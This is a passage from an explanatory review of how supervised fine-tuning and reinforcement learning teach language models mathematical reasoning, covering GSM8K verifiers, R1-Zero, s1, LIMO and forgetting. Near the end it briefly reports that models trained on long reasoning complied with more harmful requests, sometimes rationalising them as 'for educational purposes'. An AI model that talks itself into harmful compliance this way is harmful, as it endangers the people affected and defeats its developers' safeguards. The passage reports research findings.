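Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, tested how well a model could learn to solve math problems from good worked solutions. OpenAI paid freelancers from Upwork, and then workers at the data company Surge AI, to write 8,500 school math problems with solutions. Each problem took two to eight steps, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. The writers had to explain as much as possible, in their own style. Other workers then solved every problem again, and the researchers fixed or discarded any on which the answers differed. In a final check of a smaller sample, workers still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems.

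Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on 7,500 of these problems and gave them a calculator. A model with 6 billion weights solved 20.6% of new problems. When they trained it to give only the final answer, it solved 5.2%, so writing out the steps helped a great deal. But accuracy rose slowly with model size. They estimated that a model would need 10 million billion weights, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3, to solve 80%. They assumed that only size would change, and much smaller models have since done better on harder problems.

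The fine-tuned models often wrote fluent solutions that contained mistakes. One problem was to divide $100 between Jeff and Brad so that Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. The largest model correctly called Brad's share x and wrote 5x = 100. It then solved this as x = 25 instead of 20, so it gave Jeff the whole $100.

The researchers got better results by adding a separate checker, which they called a verifier:

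1. They fine-tuned a model on the human solutions for two epochs.
2. The model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and software marked each one by its final answer.
3. They trained a second model to predict whether a solution was correct.
4. For each new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions, and the system returned the one the checker scored highest.

With the full training set, the 6-billion-weight model and its checker slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion-weight model. So the small model could often write a correct solution, but not reliably on its first attempt. The comparison favors the checker in one respect, since the small model had 100 attempts and the large one had one.

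Longer training on the demonstrations improved the model's first attempts but made its attempts less varied. Over 100 epochs, the share of problems that the 6-billion-weight model solved on one try kept rising, but the share it solved at least once in 100 tries peaked within the first few epochs and then fell. The researchers therefore settled on two epochs.

The checker did not help when the training set was small, and its training counted a solution as correct even if bad reasoning happened to reach the right number. Choosing among more than about 400 solutions lowered accuracy, probably because a larger pool is more likely to include a wrong solution that the checker rates highly.

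### Changing the rules after training

A high score on new problems of a familiar kind doesn't show whether a model has learned a method or a pattern. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) therefore trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, which accepts text and images, on one set of rules and tested it on another.

One task was a card game in which the model had to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24, using each card once. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the rule each time. With a queen, a 2 and two 6s, a player can add the cards under the training rule (10 + 2 + 6 + 6 = 24). Under the test rule that sum is 26, and a correct answer is 12 × 2 × 6 ÷ 6.

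In the other task, the model followed directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions, such as "northeast", and the test used relative ones, such as "slightly left".

The model first had some SFT. The researchers then continued with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation for each. These are the scores under the changed rules:

| | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
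|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown as an image | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with street images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card scores are the share of games the model solved, and the navigation scores are the share of individual steps it got right. More SFT made the model worse in all four cases, and in navigation it almost destroyed an ability the model already had. RL improved every score, but by only about three points in the card game, where the model still failed most of the time.

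Chu and colleagues also kept the rules the same and changed the color of the cards. After training on black cards, the model given RL solved 41.2% of games with red cards, up from 23.6%, while the model given more SFT fell to 13.7%.

Part of RL's advantage came from practice in revising. A checking program responded to each attempt, and the model could try again. In the text card game, RL raised the score under the changed rule by 5.99 points with up to ten checks and by 0.48 points with one.

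SFT was still necessary before RL. When the researchers tried RL directly on the base model, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling answers from which the software couldn't extract a result to score. But after too much SFT, RL could not restore the model's performance under the changed rules, and in some examples the model kept applying the old rule.

### R1-Zero

DeepSeek had a stronger base model and skipped the demonstrations, training R1-Zero from that model using only RL on problems with checkable answers. It prompted the model to write its reasoning and then an answer, each inside tags. Software separately rewarded correct answers and use of the tags, but did not score the reasoning.

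For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and the training algorithm compared each one's reward with the others:

A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Here r is the answer's reward, and a positive A makes the answer more likely in future. Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is 1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them.

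On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers to each problem. The model also began to write much longer solutions, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. In one, it interrupted its algebra with "Wait, wait" and went back over the steps. No trainer had shown it how to do this after pretraining, but its pretraining text probably included similar reasoning. DeepSeek acknowledges that this text contained a lot of mathematics and many web pages with answers from OpenAI's models.

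R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The model was also weak at writing and general questions, which its RL had not covered. DeepSeek therefore restored a small SFT stage for R1.

DeepSeek made the demonstrations from R1-Zero's reasoning. It collected several attempts at each of a few thousand problems and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. People rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style, another model used these as examples for rewriting the rest, and people checked the results. So the trainers mainly changed the style of solutions that R1-Zero had already worked out. *DeepSeek-R1* says the main motive was to improve the product, since users prefer reasoning in the first person, and warns that this style may lead them to trust the model too much.

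| | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | AIME 2024 | Chinese olympiad 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, RL only | 46.6% | 77.9% | 88.1% |
| Base model after the small SFT stage | 71.7% | 59.0% | 58.0% |
| The same model after RL on reasoning | 72.0% | 74.0% | 73.9% |
| Finished R1 | 83.3% | 79.8% | 78.8% |

The SFT model followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but was worse at competition mathematics. DeepSeek attributes the weaker mathematics to the small number of examples. Like R1-Zero, though, the SFT model started from a base model that scored only 15.6% on the AIME, and a few thousand demonstrations raised that score by about 43 points. SFT can therefore improve reasoning if the demonstrations contain the right kind of reasoning.

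RL is harder to use when answers can't be scored reliably. DeepSeek left proofs out of its RL problems because they are hard to check. For tasks such as writing, which have no reliable automatic score, it used supervised data from human annotators and only a short period of RL. But where software can check the result, imitating trainers' answers limits reasoning more than the models' own abilities do. R1-Zero was trained without demonstrations and still scored well above the average human competitor on the AIME.

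Developers now use RL on a very large scale. Reflection's model Beam made more than 100 million attempts at tasks during four weeks of RL, and its scores were still improving as the company added computation.

### Better reasoning from a thousand examples

Two studies from early 2025 seem to contradict the idea that SFT is a poor way to teach reasoning. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, which took 26 minutes on 16 processors. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same model on 817 examples and reported a rise from 16.5% to 57.1%.

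The starting scores differ because one team scored a single answer to each problem and the other averaged the scores of 16. The test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points and small differences mean little. Both gains are still large, and both models also improved on 500 other competition problems, to 92.6% for s1 and 94.8% for LIMO.

Neither set was typical of what trainers write. Google's Gemini produced all the reasoning for s1, even though some of the questions in the larger pool came with handwritten solutions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the s1 team later made another version with reasoning from DeepSeek's R1. For LIMO, the researchers gathered official solutions, others by human experts, and answers from R1 and other models. They then selected solutions for clear structure, detailed explanation at the difficult points and very frequent checking.

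Choosing the examples well mattered more than having a lot of them. Muennighoff and colleagues began with 59,000 questions, removed those that either of two Qwen models could already solve, and selected 1,000 from 50 subject areas, favoring questions with long reasoning. Training on these 1,000 gave an AIME score of 50%, compared with 36.7% for a random 1,000 from a lightly filtered pool and 53.3% for all 59,000. But a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples, also with SFT alone, scored 72.6%, so imitation can teach more than those 1,000 examples did.

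Muennighoff and colleagues also got the model to check its work without more training. When it was about to stop reasoning, software added the word "Wait" and let it continue. In one example, the model first counted two r's in "raspberry", then reread the question after the added "Wait" and counted three. This raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, which meant two more problems solved.

### A new skill or an old one?

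Muennighoff and colleagues think the ability to reason was already in the model and that their examples just "activated" it. They compare this to the superficial alignment hypothesis from the LIMA study. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the s1 result.

There is good evidence for part of this claim. A thousand solutions can't contain all the mathematics the AIME requires. A grading model judged only 53.6% of the answers in the s1 set correct, so the model trained on them was probably learning how to approach problems more than it was learning the answers. Ye and colleagues also trained an older Qwen model of the same size on LIMO's examples, and it scored only 10.0% on the AIME. Its developers had pretrained it on less mathematical text, and the text was of lower quality.

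But the model needed the right examples to use this ability fully, and many examples are the wrong kind. When Ye and colleagues trained it on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection, its AIME score fell from 16.5% to 6.5%. They also sorted solutions to each of 500 problems into five levels of quality, regardless of who had written them. The lowest level mostly listed the basic steps, while the highest explained them and checked the work. Training on the highest level gave an AIME score about 15 points higher than training on the lowest.

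Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, ran a cleaner test of what the reasoning itself adds. They had a larger Qwen model solve about 20,000 mathematics problems and kept only solutions with correct answers. Each solution had long reasoning followed by a step-by-step summary. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-weight base model on the full solutions, a second on the summaries alone, a third on NuminaMath solutions, and a fourth on long reasoning about a simple arithmetic game.

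| Training examples | AIME 2024 | Graduate-level science | Programming | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7% | 44.1% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
| Reasoning and summaries | 66.0% | 63.3% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
| Summaries only | 17.0% | 48.3% | 40.3% | 71.7% |
| NuminaMath solutions | 14.0% | 38.4% | 20.4% | 52.8% |
| Reasoning about an arithmetic game | 41.7% | 53.0% | 43.8% | 61.3% |

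The summaries are the closest match to what a trainer would normally write. Training on them barely improved the model's performance in competition mathematics, but it led to better instruction following and higher-scoring answers to open-ended requests than training on the full reasoning did.

Long reasoning may help partly because a model trained on it writes more, and so does more computation, before it answers. But examples from the arithmetic game, which contained no competition mathematics, still raised the AIME score by 27 points. This suggests that the model learned general habits, such as checking a result and abandoning an approach that isn't working, and combined them with mathematics from pretraining. It is reasonable to say that training "activated" the mathematics, but "taught" may be just as accurate for the habits, because the model rarely used them well until it trained on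 examples of them.

Smaller models gained less. Ren and colleagues found that weaker models trained on the same examples learned to write longer reasoning but improved little or got worse, even in mathematics.

These experiments don't show that people can't write good reasoning examples. A trainer could record every false start while working on a problem, but this would be slow, since the reasoning in Ren and colleagues' examples could run to 16,000 tokens. A trainer's style may also suit the model less well than another model's. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which solutions paraphrased by a model, even with errors, could produce better results than solutions written by people. It also cites evidence that reasoning can be too long as well as too short, and that the best length is greater for harder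 tasks and smaller for stronger models.

### Does SFT only memorize?

Ren and colleagues think that earlier studies often stopped training too soon. After one epoch on the long solutions, their model was much better at mathematics but had improved little in programming and science, and it followed instructions worse than before. After eight epochs, it outperformed the base model on all of these. Its answers grew very long early in training, then shortened as its accuracy recovered.

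This doesn't overturn Chu and colleagues' result. Their demonstrations had no long reasoning, and their test rule contradicted the training rule. Ren and colleagues tested whether skills carried over from mathematics to other subjects, which didn't contradict what the model had learned. To test whether long reasoning also helps when the rule changes, a developer could add it to the demonstrations for the card game.

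The type of data may also explain some of the difference between SFT and RL. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that handle images, proposes narrowing the gap by filtering the SFT examples. It also cites work in which SFT on a stronger model's answers matched or beat RL.

Ren and colleagues' models complied with more harmful requests after training on long reasoning. Sometimes they first reasoned that the request was "for educational purposes". Safety fell much less in models trained only on the summaries, although the subject matter was the same.

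### Changing the loss

Other researchers have tried to improve SFT by changing what the loss rewards. Yu and colleagues put many of these methods into one formula:

L = −(1/N) × Σ αᵢ Σ wₜ log p(yₜ)

N is the number of demonstrations, αᵢ is the weight of a whole demonstration, and wₜ is the weight of one token. Ordinary SFT sets every weight to 1. Some methods give more weight to easy demonstrations to protect what the model can already do, while others favor hard ones to teach it something new.

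Token weights based only on the probability of the trainer's token can't separate important corrections from unusual wording, so some methods also use the probabilities of the alternatives. In the coat example, the model may give about equal probability to ten ways of beginning the second sentence, so a low probability for the trainer's choice means little. But if the model gives nearly all the probability to "$20" and the trainer has written "$25", one of them is probably wrong. A method in the survey gives such tokens extra weight, which helps if the trainer is right but teaches the error more strongly if the trainer is wrong.

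The formula with any weights still measures resemblance to the demonstration. To reward correct results, a method needs some way to check them. Some methods in the survey train on both correct and incorrect solutions and discourage the incorrect ones. Others use SFT on demonstrations for problems the model always fails, and RL for problems it sometimes solves.

### Forgetting

A model that learns a new task may get worse at old ones. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT and RL at similar performance on a new task and found that RL preserved earlier abilities significantly better. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's outputs on the new task had moved from the base model's, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

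The coat problem shows why the two methods might differ. Suppose the base model sometimes solves it by writing "80 × 1.25 × 0.75 = 75". RL makes that solution more common, which takes only a small change. SFT pushes the model toward the trainer's three sentences, even if the base model would almost never have written them. Both models get the price right, but the SFT model has moved further from the base model. Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL tends toward whichever of the many successful solutions is closest to the base model, whereas SFT can end up arbitrarily far from it.

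The result fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that penalizing changes in a model's predictions during SFT prevented most of the loss of known facts. It also suggests that forgetting depends more on how much the demonstrations differ from the model's usual output than on the use of SFT itself. Ren and colleagues add that such comparisons often start from instruction-tuned models, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the new training from the effects of the earlier instruction tuning.

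Developers can reduce that distance by changing the demonstrations. In several methods that Yu and colleagues describe, the model first tries each problem. If it succeeds, its solution becomes the demonstration. If it fails, the developer gives it the reference answer, the model rewrites the solution in its own way, and the developer keeps the new version if it is correct. A trainer's answer can still guide the model, but the model no longer has to copy the trainer's wording.
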